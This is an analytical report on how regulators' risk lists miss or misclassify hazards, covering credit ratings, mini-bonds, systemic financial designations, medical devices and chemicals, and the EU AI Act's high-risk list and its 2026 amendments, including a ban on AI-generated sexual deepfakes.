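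Angelides (2010), chairman of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, reported that Moody's rated 42,625 mortgage securities triple-A from 2000 through 2007. Only four American corporations had that rating when he spoke. In 2006, Moody's gave it to $869 billion worth of mortgage securities, 83% of which it later downgraded. The commission blamed flawed computer models, pressure from the financial firms that paid for the ratings, the pursuit of market share and a lack of resources at Moody's.

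Moody's still ranked tranches of pooled loans in roughly the right order, but it gave far too many of them the top grade. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, counted 36,346 tranches, backed by loans of all kinds, that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008. Nearly a third of them had been triple-A. More than half of all the tranches Moody's rated were triple-A, so those with lower ratings were at least twice as likely to be downgraded as those with the top rating.

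A regulator who applies one rule to all triple-A debt needs that grade to indicate the same default risk for every type of debt. *Credit Ratings Across Asset Classes* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund, 2017) compared default rates for debt that started with the same rating, and found large and lasting differences between broad types of debt and between kinds of pooled loans. The problem was older than the mortgage boom, since an earlier version of the study, described in *All credit ratings not created equal* (2011), found that at least one of the three big agencies had rated private debt too generously compared with public bonds over the previous 30 years.

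Cornaggia and colleagues attribute the differences to the agencies' incentives and to real differences in the kinds of risk. They doubt that a regulatory requirement could make ratings comparable. Without comparable ratings, banks and insurers that must hold highly rated debt can pick whichever type the agencies grade most leniently, much as banks moved into assets whose official weights were too low.

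### Downgrades and final losses

The triple-A mortgage securities look much better when judged by investors' eventual losses. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, by Ospina and Uhlig, compares ratings with losses up to December 2013. *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018), a post on a statistics blog, quotes their finding that triple-A subprime securities had lost only 0.42% of their principal on average. Triple-A securities backed by prime loans, made to the most reliable borrowers, had lost 2.2%, probably because subprime deals had more lower-rated tranches to absorb losses first. Ospina and Uhlig don't deny that even 0.42% is a large loss for such highly rated debt.

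A downgraded security can still repay its investors in full, because an agency downgrades a security when it expects larger losses, and investors lose principal only when the payments fall short. In the example above, suppose the agency first expects the loans to lose $5 million and later expects $18 million. The triple-A tranche is now much riskier, because another $2 million in losses would use up the $20 million cushion, and the agency should downgrade it. If the losses then stop at $18 million, the tranche's holders still get all their money back.

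The two sets of figures also cover different securities. The 83% is for securities that Moody's rated in 2006, near the peak of the housing market, while Ospina and Uhlig's averages cover several years of deals. Their data leave out collateralised debt obligations, which repackaged tranches from many mortgage deals into new securities, often with a triple-A rating. Merrill Lynch lost billions of dollars on mortgage-related securities that were supposed to be even safer than triple-A.

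Whether the ratings failed depends partly on who held the securities. An insurer that could wait until 2013 would have lost little on the average triple-A subprime security. But the commission found that some financial firms relied on tens of billions of dollars in loans that were backed by subprime securities and had to be renewed every night. Such a firm could collapse as soon as its lenders doubted the collateral, whatever the securities eventually paid. Downgrades could also do damage, because a lower rating can increase the capital a bank must hold against a security. The bank may then have to find more capital or sell the security, even if every payment has arrived on time.

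The ratings failed badly as a guide for regulators trying to prevent a financial panic. They were also too optimistic about final repayment, but much less so than the downgrades suggest.

People can also become less careful when something is labeled safe. Citigroup's chief executive told the commission that a large holding of highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention".

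### London Capital & Finance's mini-bonds

Ordinary savers rarely study credit ratings, but in Britain they can more easily check whether the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has authorised a firm and whether it regulates the product. In *Thursday 17th December 2020*, the Treasury minister Glen (2020) told Parliament that London Capital & Finance (LCF) was authorised but its main product was unregulated. The product was a "mini-bond", a loan to the company that the saver can't sell to anyone else.

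LCF sold mini-bonds with advertised returns of up to 8% and lent the money to small businesses. It wrongly described the bonds as fixed-rate ISAs, a type of tax-free savings account, according to City A.M.'s *FCA failed to properly regulate London Capital & Finance, inquiry finds*. The FCA ordered LCF to withdraw its advertising in December 2018, and the firm went into administration, a form of insolvency, on 30 January 2019, according to the FCA's *Independent investigation into London Capital & Finance*. By then, LCF had issued more than £237 million of mini-bonds to 11,625 people, or about £20,000 each, based on figures in Private Banker International's *FCA repeatedly failed to spot LCF red flags, investigation finds*.

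LCF's bonds were a miss if the list consists of regulated products. But the FCA supervised the firm that sold them, so it could have acted earlier. Dame Elizabeth Gloster, the retired judge who led the official inquiry, found that the FCA's approach to its "perimeter", the boundary of what it regulates, was "unduly limited". The December 2018 order supports this, because it stopped the advertising without any change in the status of mini-bonds. In its *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation*, the FCA apologised for its errors. It accepted all nine recommendations Gloster addressed to it, and she made four more to the Treasury.

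Gloster investigated LCF because it had collapsed, so the case can't show how often mini-bonds fail or whether they are riskier than regulated products. It does show that a list's omissions can themselves cause harm, because supervisors may neglect what lies outside the list and customers may assume that a firm's authorisation covers everything it sells.

### Four companies that the US called systemic

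After the 2008 crisis, Congress provided for a list of companies whose failure could threaten the whole financial system. Banks already had regulators, but some of the worst trouble had come from other companies. The insurer American International Group (AIG) had sold protection against losses on mortgage securities without having to set aside capital for it, and needed a $182 billion bailout, according to Fortune's *GE deemed no longer too big to fail* (2016). The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 let a new body, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, designate companies other than banks as systemically important. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would then supervise them under stricter rules.

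The council designated four companies. According to the Congressional Research Service, all four had lost the designation by October 2018. The table combines that account with dates from Dechert's *And Then There Was One* (2017) and details from American Banker's *Prudential, the last nonbank SIFI, sheds the label*.

| Company | Designated | Lost the label | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Restructured; the council removed the label |
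| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Broke itself up; the council removed the label |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | The council removed the label |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Sued the council and won |

None of the four failed while it had the label, but that is very weak evidence that the council was wrong to choose them. Together they spent about 14 company-years on the list. Even if each had a 5% chance of failing in any given year, an alarmingly high rate for a large insurer, the chance of no failures would still have been about 50%. AIG's near-collapse doesn't count in the list's favour either, because it came five years before the designation. By 2013 AIG had shrunk, and Financial Advisor's *Once Feared on Wall Street, Dodd-Frank’s Watchdog Is in Retreat* notes that Prudential and MetLife were both bigger. The council never designated Berkshire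 Hathaway or BlackRock, the world's largest money manager.

The label may also have made some of these companies less dangerous. *The Last SIFI*, an essay in the Stanford Law Review, argues that AIG, GE Capital and MetLife shrank or simplified themselves to escape it. If so, the list achieved part of its purpose even though it ended up empty. The essay objects to Prudential's release because Prudential had neither shrunk nor simplified itself and had become more important to the financial system since 2013. Its release followed the Treasury's signal that it would change how the council made designations (Braun 2021).

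Much of the dispute was about whether a designation should depend on how likely a company was to fail. The council designated companies for the damage their failure would do. The judge in MetLife's case ruled that the council should also have shown that MetLife had an actual, not just a theoretical, potential to become insolvent. The Treasury later proposed that the council designate a company only if it was sure the company was likely to get into trouble.

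Requiring proof that a company is likely to fail would help keep harmless companies off the list, but the list would also miss more unexpected failures. The commission found that before 2008, AIG's own senior managers didn't understand the terms and risks of the contracts that ruined it. A council that had to prove AIG was likely to fail would probably have left it off the list.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

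Banks have a separate list of global systemically important banks, which included eight US banks in 2023. Silicon Valley Bank, with a little over $200 billion in assets, was not one of them. A 2018 law had kept the strictest standards for those eight and let the Federal Reserve ease the rules for other large banks. Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, which found that Silicon Valley Bank had lower capital and liquidity requirements as a result. (Liquidity is the cash, or assets it can quickly sell, that a bank keeps to meet withdrawals.)

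California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March 2023 after a run by its depositors. US deposit insurance normally covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and the insurer must choose the cheapest way to deal with a failed bank. The "systemic-risk exception" lifts the cost rule when following it would seriously threaten the economy or financial stability. That Sunday, the authorities used the exception to protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and at a smaller failed bank, Signature. The government therefore treated Silicon Valley Bank as a danger to the financial system, even though the bank had not been in the strictest regulatory tier.

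It is less clear that a place in the top tier would have saved Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Reserve (2023) first blamed the bank's managers, who had failed to manage their risks, and then its own supervisors, who hadn't fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and did too little about those they found. It judged that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* rejects the emphasis on the 2018 changes and points to inflation and the Federal Reserve's tightening of financial conditions. Both could be right, since a larger cushion matters most when interest rates rise sharply. The Federal Reserve cautions that its staff wrote the review with hindsight and in less than seven weeks.

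Credit Suisse was on the list of global systemically important banks when it failed, nine days after Silicon Valley Bank. Its customers had been withdrawing money for months. On 15 March the Swiss authorities announced that it met the capital and liquidity requirements for systemically important banks, and on 19 March they arranged its sale to UBS, with state support. The list correctly identified Credit Suisse as a bank whose failure would matter widely, but the extra rules for listed banks didn't prevent that failure.

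The three bank failures provide little evidence about the list's accuracy. If you count Credit Suisse as covered and Silicon Valley Bank and Signature as misses, coverage is one in three, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 91%. Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the failures as independent, when they happened within ten days of each other and fear spread between banks. Counting the two misses also depends on officials' judgment, made over a weekend, that large depositors had to be protected. Officials may have overestimated the danger, and nobody can observe what would have happened if those depositors had taken losses.

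A single case can still refute a claim that allows no exceptions. Credit Suisse met the strictest tier's requirements and still failed within days. After Silicon Valley Bank, regulators can't assume they could safely let every bank below that tier fail. The danger posed by a bank's failure can also change faster than the bank's size. In March 2023 many other US banks had lost money on bonds as interest rates rose, so a run on one medium-sized bank could alarm depositors elsewhere in a way it might not have two years earlier.

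## Case histories of products whose risk class changed after harm

A count of misses shows how much harm a list failed to cover, but not why the regulator got those items wrong. To find that out, you have to follow a single product from its first classification to the day the rules changed. Lists can fail in at least four ways:

- Wrong class: the regulator assessed the product but rated it too low.
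- Requirements not applied: the regulator rated the product high-risk but let companies sell it without meeting the high-risk rules.
- Never assessed: companies sold the product without any regulator having classified it.
- Changed use: the regulator rated the product for one use, and people later put it to a riskier one.

Better listing criteria would help only with a wrong class.

### Vaginal mesh

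Surgical mesh is a thin net that surgeons implant to reinforce weak tissue. In pelvic organ prolapse, the bladder, womb or rectum drops into the vagina, and surgeons can support the organ with mesh placed through a cut in the vaginal wall. The FDA put surgical mesh in Class II (moderate risk) in 1988 and moved mesh for this operation to Class III (high risk) in 2016.

The problem with transvaginal mesh began with a new use of an existing product. Surgeons had repaired hernias with mesh since the 1950s. According to FDA's *Surgical Mesh for Transvaginal Repair of Pelvic Organ Prolapse* (2019), gynaecologists began cutting surgical mesh to shape and placing it through the vagina in the 1990s, after the FDA had classified the mesh. Manufacturers then designed products for the new operation. The original class may have been right for hernia mesh, which stayed in Class II after the 2016 change.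 The FDA's mistake was to accept that class for an implant in a different part of the body.

Under the lighter 510(k) route, an older mesh could serve as the predicate for a new one. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* traces many pelvic meshes back to the ProteGen sling, whose predicate was a hernia mesh that nobody had tested in the pelvic floor. The manufacturer withdrew ProteGen after reports of complications, but *Global Convergence on the Bioethics of Surgical Implants* notes that its clearance still allowed later meshes to be cleared. The FDA didn't ask for original clinical studies of any of them.

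Sources disagree about when the FDA first cleared mesh for prolapse. FDA documents give 1992 for the first clearances that named prolapse as a use (*Reclassification of Surgical Mesh for Transvaginal Pelvic Organ Prolapse Repair*, 2014) and 2002 for the first product made specifically for prolapse (*Urogynecologic Surgical Mesh*, 2011). Mezher (2016) also gives 1992 in *FDA Increases Regulatory Requirements for Transvaginal Mesh*, but *The Role of Vaginal Mesh Procedures in Pelvic Organ Prolapse Surgery* dates the first product designed for prolapse to 2001. The FDA's 2019 summary describes ProteGen, cleared in 1996, as a prolapse mesh. This is probably an error, because FDA's *Surgical Mesh for Treatment of Women with Pelvic Organ Prolapse* (2011) quotes its cleared use as "pubourethral support", which means treating incontinence.

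The FDA received more than 1,000 reports of problems with pelvic mesh from 2005 to 2007. In October 2008 it warned doctors about these problems but described serious complications as rare. It received another 1,503 reports about prolapse repairs alone from 2008 to 2010, and in July 2011 it said serious complications were not rare.

Those reports greatly understated the problem. By industry estimates, US surgeons did about 300,000 prolapse operations in 2010, used mesh in a third of them, and placed it through the vagina in three-quarters of those, or about 75,000 operations. A review of 110 studies found that the mesh wore through the vaginal wall within a year in about 10% of women. At that rate, the 2010 operations alone would have led to some 7,700 cases, five times the number of reports in three years.

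From 2011 to 2013 the FDA received 19,043 reports of harm from prolapse mesh, nearly 13 times as many as in the previous three years. But the share of procedures using mesh fell from 30% in 2011 to 23% in 2013, according to RAPS (2016), the news service of a professional society for regulatory specialists. Publicity, lawsuits and delayed complications in women with older implants probably explain most of the rise in reports.

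Comparisons between operations are better evidence than the reports. In a review that the FDA cited, 7.2% of women with mesh placed through the vagina needed another operation for complications, compared with 1.9% after traditional repair. The researchers had followed the women with mesh for only about half as long. Mesh often restored the anatomy better than traditional repair, but it didn't improve women's quality of life any more.

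In September 2011 an expert panel advised the FDA to move the mesh to Class III. The FDA began ordering manufacturers to study their products in January 2012, and most stopped selling them instead. The agency changed the class in January 2016 but declined to ban or recall the mesh because it might still help some women with severe or recurrent prolapse (FDA, *Obstetrical and Gynecological Devices; Reclassification of Surgical Mesh*, 2016). In April 2019 the FDA ordered the last two manufacturers to stop selling it, saying it needed evidence that mesh worked better than surgery without it (quoted in American Hospital Association, 2019).

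In the completed studies, the last mesh products on the market were about as safe and effective as traditional repair after 36 months, according to an FDA timeline. The agency still considers their risks too high for their benefits, because mesh can wear through tissue, which can't happen in a repair without mesh. The studies also covered only products whose manufacturers chose to defend them, so they are weak evidence about the dozens that had already left the market.

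### Metal-on-metal hips

Most artificial hips have a metal or ceramic ball that moves in a plastic socket. In a metal-on-metal hip both surfaces are metal, and as they rub together they shed tiny particles into the surrounding tissue and the blood.

The FDA classified metal-on-metal hips correctly from the start. An expert panel recommended a lower class in 1982, but the agency decided that too little was known about the hips and put them in Class III in 1987, according to the Federal Register's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2013). The classification had little effect because manufacturers had sold hips of this type before the device law of 1976, and under that law such devices could use the 510(k) route until the FDA issued an order requiring full approval. In 1990 Congress told the agency to set a timetable for these orders. The FDA issued the order for metal-on-metal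 hips, *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2016), more than 28 years after classifying them.

DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, introduced its Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) in 2003. It came in two versions, a total hip replacement and a "resurfacing" implant, which caps the top of the thigh bone instead of replacing it. The FDA cleared the total hip, the ASR XL, in 2008. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) describes how Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its ancestry through earlier devices. The application relied on a "split predicate", meaning that each of the implant's three main features had appeared in an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined them.

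*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013) traces a family tree of 95 devices back to three hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Surgeons had stopped using all three long before 2008 because patients needed repeat operations much more often than with other hips. The McKee-Farrar mostly failed by coming loose from the bone, although *Revision Arthroplasty for Bilateral McKee-Farrar Hip Prostheses 48 Years Following Implantation* describes a patient whose pair lasted 48 years. The FDA had no power to reject a predicate just because its manufacturer had discontinued it.

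The FDA accepted the ASR's ball size, among other features, as similar to its predecessors', although the ball was larger. Researchers later examined more than 2,000 failed metal-on-metal hips of various makes and found that a larger ball was among the features associated with more wear, according to FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*. The hips had also worn more than the laboratory tests submitted for clearance had predicted. The sample included only failed hips, so it can't show how much the larger ball raised the risk, but it suggests that equivalence was a poor test of safety here.

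In 2007, the year before the FDA cleared the ASR XL, Australia's joint registry reported high rates of repeat surgery for the ASR. *Framing the failure of medical implants* covers the resurfacing version, so the warning concerned a product closely related to the US one. About 93,000 patients worldwide had received one of the two versions by the recall in August 2010, according to *Living with a recalled implant*. UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) reports that repair operations for metal-on-metal hips in general were often at least four times as common as those for traditional hip replacements.

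Ardaugh and colleagues argue that a clinical trial might have revealed the ASR's higher failure rate, since it was visible in the Australian registry after nine months. But trials for full approval often last no longer than that, so they might have missed it too. No metal-on-metal total hip now has FDA approval.

The FDA had seen the danger of the ASR but didn't act on its own rating. The ASR therefore counts as covered if you score the FDA's list by device class, but as a miss if you score it by review route, as most of the recall studies did.

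### Chemicals exempted from review

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 exempted the roughly 62,000 chemicals already on the US market from review. GAO reported in 2005 that EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of them and had used the act to restrict only five chemicals or groups of chemicals. In 2016 Congress told EPA to start reviewing the rest.

Unlike older chemicals, new kinds of medical device are on the high-risk list by default. A device with no predicate goes into Class III automatically and stays there until the FDA decides that a lower class is safe. The default matters a great deal when a regulator has tens of thousands of items to assess and can assess only a few each year.

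The exempted chemicals included PFOS and PFOA, two members of the PFAS family. Companies used PFOS in stain repellents and firefighting foam. In 1998 its main manufacturer, 3M, told EPA that it had found PFOS in the blood of the general public, and in 2000 3M announced that it would stop making the chemical. EPA designated both chemicals as hazardous substances under the federal clean-up law in 2024.

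A review in the 1970s might not have caught these PFAS, because laboratories had tested few others for EPA to compare them with. EPA also reviewed many later PFAS as new chemicals and allowed companies to sell them, so the exemption explains only part of the problem.

### From bisphenol A to bisphenol S

Manufacturers long used bisphenol A (BPA), which can act like the hormone oestrogen, to develop the print on till receipts. The European Union restricted BPA in receipt paper from January 2020. The EU's chemicals agency had warned in 2015 that manufacturers would probably switch to bisphenol S (BPS), a close relative suspected of similar effects, and many did. In January 2023 the agency added BPS to its list of substances of very high concern.

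The restriction on BPA may have shifted some of the harm to BPS, so a regulator who counted only exposure to BPA could overstate the restriction's success. Nobody knows how much harm shifted, because the effects of low doses of either chemical are hard to measure in people.

Regulators can prevent this kind of switch by listing a whole family at once. When the EU banned BPA in food packaging in December 2024, it included other bisphenols that it had classified as hazardous. But a broader family listing can include harmless chemicals, and a family as varied as PFAS probably has some.

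### Time from warning to reclassification

| Case | Failure | First public warning | Change in status | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaginal mesh | Changed use, then wrong class | FDA notice, October 2008 | Class III, January 2016 | 7 years |
| Metal-on-metal hips | Requirements not applied | Australian registry, 2007 | Approval required, February 2016 | About 9 years |
| PFOS | Never assessed | 3M's report to EPA, 1998 | Hazardous substance, 2024 | 26 years |
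| Bisphenol S | Unlisted substitute | EU agency's warning, 2015 | Very high concern, January 2023 | 7 to 8 years |

These delays depend heavily on what counts as the first warning. For hip implants, the delay is about 15 years if counted from 2001, when an FDA panel warned that nobody understood the long-term effects of the metal particles. The figures also overstate how long people went unprotected, because many products were withdrawn before regulators acted. DePuy recalled the ASR more than five years before the FDA required approval, most mesh had left the market before its class changed, and 3M phased out PFOS long before EPA listed it.

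Cases picked because something went wrong can't show which kind of failure is most common. They also make the early warnings look clearer than they were, because they leave out the many other warnings that registries and regulators receive and that come to nothing.

In 2011 the FDA and its expert panel found that nobody had adequately shown mini-slings, small strips of mesh for treating incontinence, to be safe and effective. The agency ordered seven manufacturers to study them. The results, which the FDA published in 2024, showed that mini-slings worked as well as standard slings over three years, with similar rates of complications and repeat surgery. Moving mini-slings to Class III in 2011 would probably have been a false alarm.

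### Devices moved to a lower class

Regulators also move products to lower risk classes. In January 2020 the FDA moved several kinds of software that mark suspicious areas on medical images, including mammograms, from Class III to Class II. It had decided that specific requirements, such as testing the software with human readers, were enough to control the risks. In December 2018 it had done the same for electroconvulsive therapy machines used to treat catatonia or severe depression in patients aged 13 or over. Like the metal-on-metal hips, these machines had been in Class III for decades without needing full approval.

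Moves to a lower class are evidence that some listed devices were less dangerous than their class implied, but they don't prove the original listing was a mistake. Many devices start in Class III only because they are new, so a move down may mean that the FDA has now assessed them. A lack of reported harm can also mislead. If software misses a tumour on a mammogram, the patient and her doctor may never learn it was there.

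In August 2001, a panel also considered moving metal-on-metal hips down to Class II, but voted five to two against it. Two years later, DePuy introduced the ASR, a metal-on-metal hip.

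## The first official lists of high-risk AI uses and how they were amended

Surgeons had been implanting metal-on-metal hips for decades by the time the FDA put them in its high-risk class. EU lawmakers had much less experience to draw on when they began listing high-risk uses of AI in 2020. They have revised the list several times since, so you can compare what each version covered with what they later had to add in response to events.

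### From the 2020 test to the 2021 list

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, suggested a two-part test in a White Paper in February 2020. An AI application would count as high-risk if it was used in a risky sector, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and that use was also likely to create significant risks. Software that books hospital appointments would meet only the first condition, since a fault would seldom hurt anyone.

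The Commission made exceptions for recruitment and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces), which it would treat as high-risk in every sector. Without these exceptions, the test would have missed hiring software in any industry not on the list of sectors.

The draft AI Act of April 2021 dropped the test and sorted AI into tiers, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* sets out:

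| Tier | What the 2021 draft put there | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Harmful subliminal manipulation, exploiting vulnerable groups such as children, social scoring, most police use of live facial recognition in public | Ban |
| High-risk | AI in products that need an outside safety check, such as lifts and medical devices; uses named in Annex III | Checks before sale, good data, documentation, human oversight |
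| Transparency | Chatbots, emotion recognition, deepfakes | Duty to tell people |
| Minimal risk | Everything else | Voluntary codes of conduct |

The product laws were in Annex II of the draft and are in Annex I of the final Act. Annex III, the list of uses, covers eight areas:

| Area | Example of a listed use in 2021 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric identification | Recognising faces at a distance | Errors can discriminate by age, ethnicity, sex or disability |
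| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in traffic control and in water, gas and electricity supply | A failure could endanger many lives |
| Education | Deciding admissions, assessing students | The result can shape a person's whole career |
| Employment | Screening job applications | Livelihoods are at stake, and past discrimination may continue |
| Essential services | Deciding on benefits, scoring credit, dispatching ambulances | People depend on these services |
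| Law enforcement | Predicting who will reoffend | Police have much more power than the people they investigate |
| Migration and borders | Assessing asylum claims | Applicants are often vulnerable and depend on the outcome |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges to apply the law | Bias and errors could deny someone a fair trial |

The Commission was making a prediction when it described the listed systems as ones whose risks had "already materialised or are likely to materialise in the near future". It explained how each use could hurt someone but did not estimate how often this would happen.

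Annex III named 21 uses in 2021, and 11 of them were for police or border authorities. In nearly all 21, the harm would come from an institution making a bad decision about someone, such as wrongly refusing them a loan or suspecting them of a crime. The main exceptions were infrastructure and emergency dispatch, where a fault could kill people directly. The list did not cover harm that private individuals do to each other with AI.

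The Commission deliberately kept the list short. It had considered putting the same requirements on all AI systems, but preferred to regulate only the high-risk ones to keep compliance costs down. *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing on the proposal, reports that experts and interest groups generally supported it but wanted changes, including a longer list of prohibited systems.

### Chatbots and deepfakes in the 2021 draft

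The draft's main rule for chatbots was that people must know they are talking to a machine. Anyone who used AI to make a deepfake had to disclose that it was artificial, with exceptions for purposes such as art and free expression.

Police software for *detecting* deepfakes, on the other hand, was high-risk. This makes sense if the worry is about institutions, because a faulty detector could help to convict an innocent person. But it also means that the drafters knew about deepfakes and judged that a label would be enough. A label helps when viewers might be deceived, but it does little for a woman whose colleagues are passing round a fake nude picture of her, since the picture humiliates her whether or not they believe it.

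### Separate rules for general-purpose models

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the member states were still working on the draft AI Act. ChatGPT didn't fit the draft's risk tiers well, because the Commission had classified AI systems by intended purpose and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The same model can write a poem, sort job applications or explain a chemistry experiment. A company that sold it as a recruitment tool would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, while one that offered it as a general chatbot would mostly have had to tell users that it was a machine.

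Member states had already discussed general-purpose AI in 2021, but ChatGPT made the problem urgent. The final Act, adopted in June 2024, has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. Their developers must document each model and give information to companies that build on it. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents. By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. According to the law firm Cooley, the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

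Annex III depended on knowing each system's purpose in advance, so adding a few more uses to it would not have solved the problem. Lawmakers needed a second list based on what a model can do.

EU legislators also extended the original list during the negotiations. The 2021 proposal mostly required only disclosure for emotion recognition, although it classed the technology as high-risk when police or border authorities used it. The final Act classes it as high-risk in general and bans it in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety uses. Legislators also added AI for life and health insurance and AI intended to influence elections to Annex III.

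### The power to update the list

Lawmakers expected the list to go out of date, so Article 7 of the Act lets the European Commission change Annex III without a new law. According to the Commission's first yearly review of the lists, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), it can add a use only if the system is intended for one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The Commission can also remove a use if it shows that the use is no longer high-risk and that removal wouldn't reduce people's overall protection.

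The first condition matters most when a new kind of product appears. Some respondents to a public consultation wanted to list AI that collects debts. The Commission thought debt collection could fall under essential services or justice, so it could probably add this use itself. Other respondents worried about chatbots that offer companionship or emotional support, and one member state asked whether self-help chatbots should count as high-risk. These chatbots don't clearly belong to any of the eight areas, so the Commission might need a new law to list them.

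The Commission replied that other rules cover part of the problem. For example, a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression may be a medical device, and one that manipulates people may be illegal. It conceded that most other self-help chatbots don't match any listed use and promised to monitor them. The Commission doesn't have to review the eight areas themselves until August 2028.

The second condition makes the original list the standard for later additions. This keeps the list consistent but also preserves any mistakes in it. If lawmakers overestimated the danger of a listed use, the Commission can justify adding other uses that are no more dangerous than that one.

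The Commission wants a "demonstrable and comparable risk" before it adds a use to Annex III, and its first review recommended no additions. One member state had suggested listing AI that helps authorities decide who gets a driving licence, a gun licence or a permit to handle explosives, but the Commission found "scant evidence" that this was necessary. It also saw little evidence of high risk from AI tutors for people who study on their own, and found no incidents involving them.

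Requiring evidence keeps the list from growing with every new worry. But if the Commission waits for incidents before adding a use, its updates will no longer be predictions. The 2021 list included uses whose risks were only likely to appear, while later candidates seem to face a stricter test.

### The 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes

Article 7 covers only high-risk uses. To ban a use, the EU has to amend the Act itself, which it first did in July 2026.

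The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, mainly to make the Act easier to comply with by postponing and simplifying its rules. The proposal did not include a new ban. Around the new year, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images, which caused an international scandal. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its first amendments to the proposal in March and its final position in June.

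In May, between the two votes, the Commission published its review, for which it had sorted reported AI incidents by the Act's categories and found a gap. The Act already banned AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities. Those bans didn't cover software that makes fake nude pictures of people, however harmful the pictures were, because the software doesn't manipulate the victims into doing anything.

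The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made it illegal, from 2 December 2026, to sell or use AI to make child sexual abuse material, or to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. According to Cooley, systems already on the market are not exempt. The regulation doesn't mention Grok, but it refers to the spread of "nudification" apps since the AI Act was adopted.

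For companies that supply AI systems, the ban applies in two situations:

- The system is intended to make such material.
- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical changes, and the company hasn't taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent this.

Suitable steps include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and correcting misuse that users report. People and organisations that use an AI system break the ban only if they use it to make such material.

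The second situation differs from the original 2021 draft, which required developers to consider foreseeable misuse only if a system's intended purpose had already made it high-risk. An image generator sold for advertising or art would not have met that condition. Now its maker can break the law because of what customers can easily do with it, even if the instructions forbid that use.

### Postponed duties and a narrower product list

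The same regulation postponed the duties for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products will follow in August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Union said it delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A company can keep selling a high-risk system without meeting the duties if the system was on the market before those dates and the company doesn't significantly change its design.

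Similarly, the FDA put metal-on-metal hips in the right class but did not impose that class's requirements for 28 years. The EU's delay is far shorter, but the duties attached to Annex III will apply more than six and a half years after its first draft.

Because the Annex III duties were delayed, they can't have prevented much harm yet, although some companies may have prepared early. Researchers can therefore test the list fairly cleanly against harm that occurs between April 2021 and December 2027, provided they leave out earlier incidents that may have inspired the list.

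Lawmakers also shortened the list of products. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. Lawmakers moved AI in machinery from the Act's main high-risk rules to the separate machinery law, which will get its own AI requirements. According to the regulation, the old definition risked classifying too many systems as high-risk. This was a prediction, since the duties had never applied.

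### Colorado and South Korea

Other governments drew up similar lists. Colorado's 2024 AI law covered systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance and healthcare. In 2025 the state legislature postponed the law before companies had to comply.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026. Its list of "high-impact" AI overlaps heavily with Annex III but also includes nuclear facilities. The Act lets the government add whole new areas by decree, so South Korea could list companion chatbots without passing a new law, which the EU might have to do.

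Both governments wrote their lists after the Commission had published its draft, so neither list is independent support for the EU's choices. Both lists also concentrate on important decisions and essential services, so, like the EU's, they miss harm between private individuals. South Korea deals with generative AI mainly through separate labelling rules, much as the EU did in 2021.

### Failure or maintenance

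You could read these amendments as proof that the list failed, because within about five years EU lawmakers had to add rules for the most widely used kind of AI and ban a practice that the first draft had only required labels for. You could also argue that no list will be right the first time and that a good system finds and corrects its mistakes.

Sexual deepfakes are stronger evidence of failure than ChatGPT. The drafters knew in 2021 that people could make deepfakes but put them in too low a tier, the equivalent of assigning a medical device to the wrong class. ChatGPT is a weaker case because no chatbot had both comparable abilities and nearly as many users when the Commission wrote its draft. Negotiations are also meant to correct gaps in a draft, and lawmakers used them to address general-purpose models before the Act was adopted.

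The speed of the 2026 ban supports the more favourable reading. The regulation appeared about seven months after the Grok scandal, whereas the FDA reclassified vaginal mesh more than seven years after first warning about it. But the EU took more than five years if you count from April 2021, when the Commission first wrote a rule for deepfakes.

The timing was also lucky, because Parliament and the member states were already negotiating changes to the Act when the scandal broke and could add the ban to that bill. The original Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption. The official procedures for updating the lists contributed little, since Article 7 doesn't cover bans and the Commission's review came out about two months after Parliament's first amendments.

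Correcting a list after harm works best when the harm is limited or reversible. Even here, the ban came too late for people whose pictures had already spread. If a danger could kill thousands of people at once, there might be no chance to learn from the first case.
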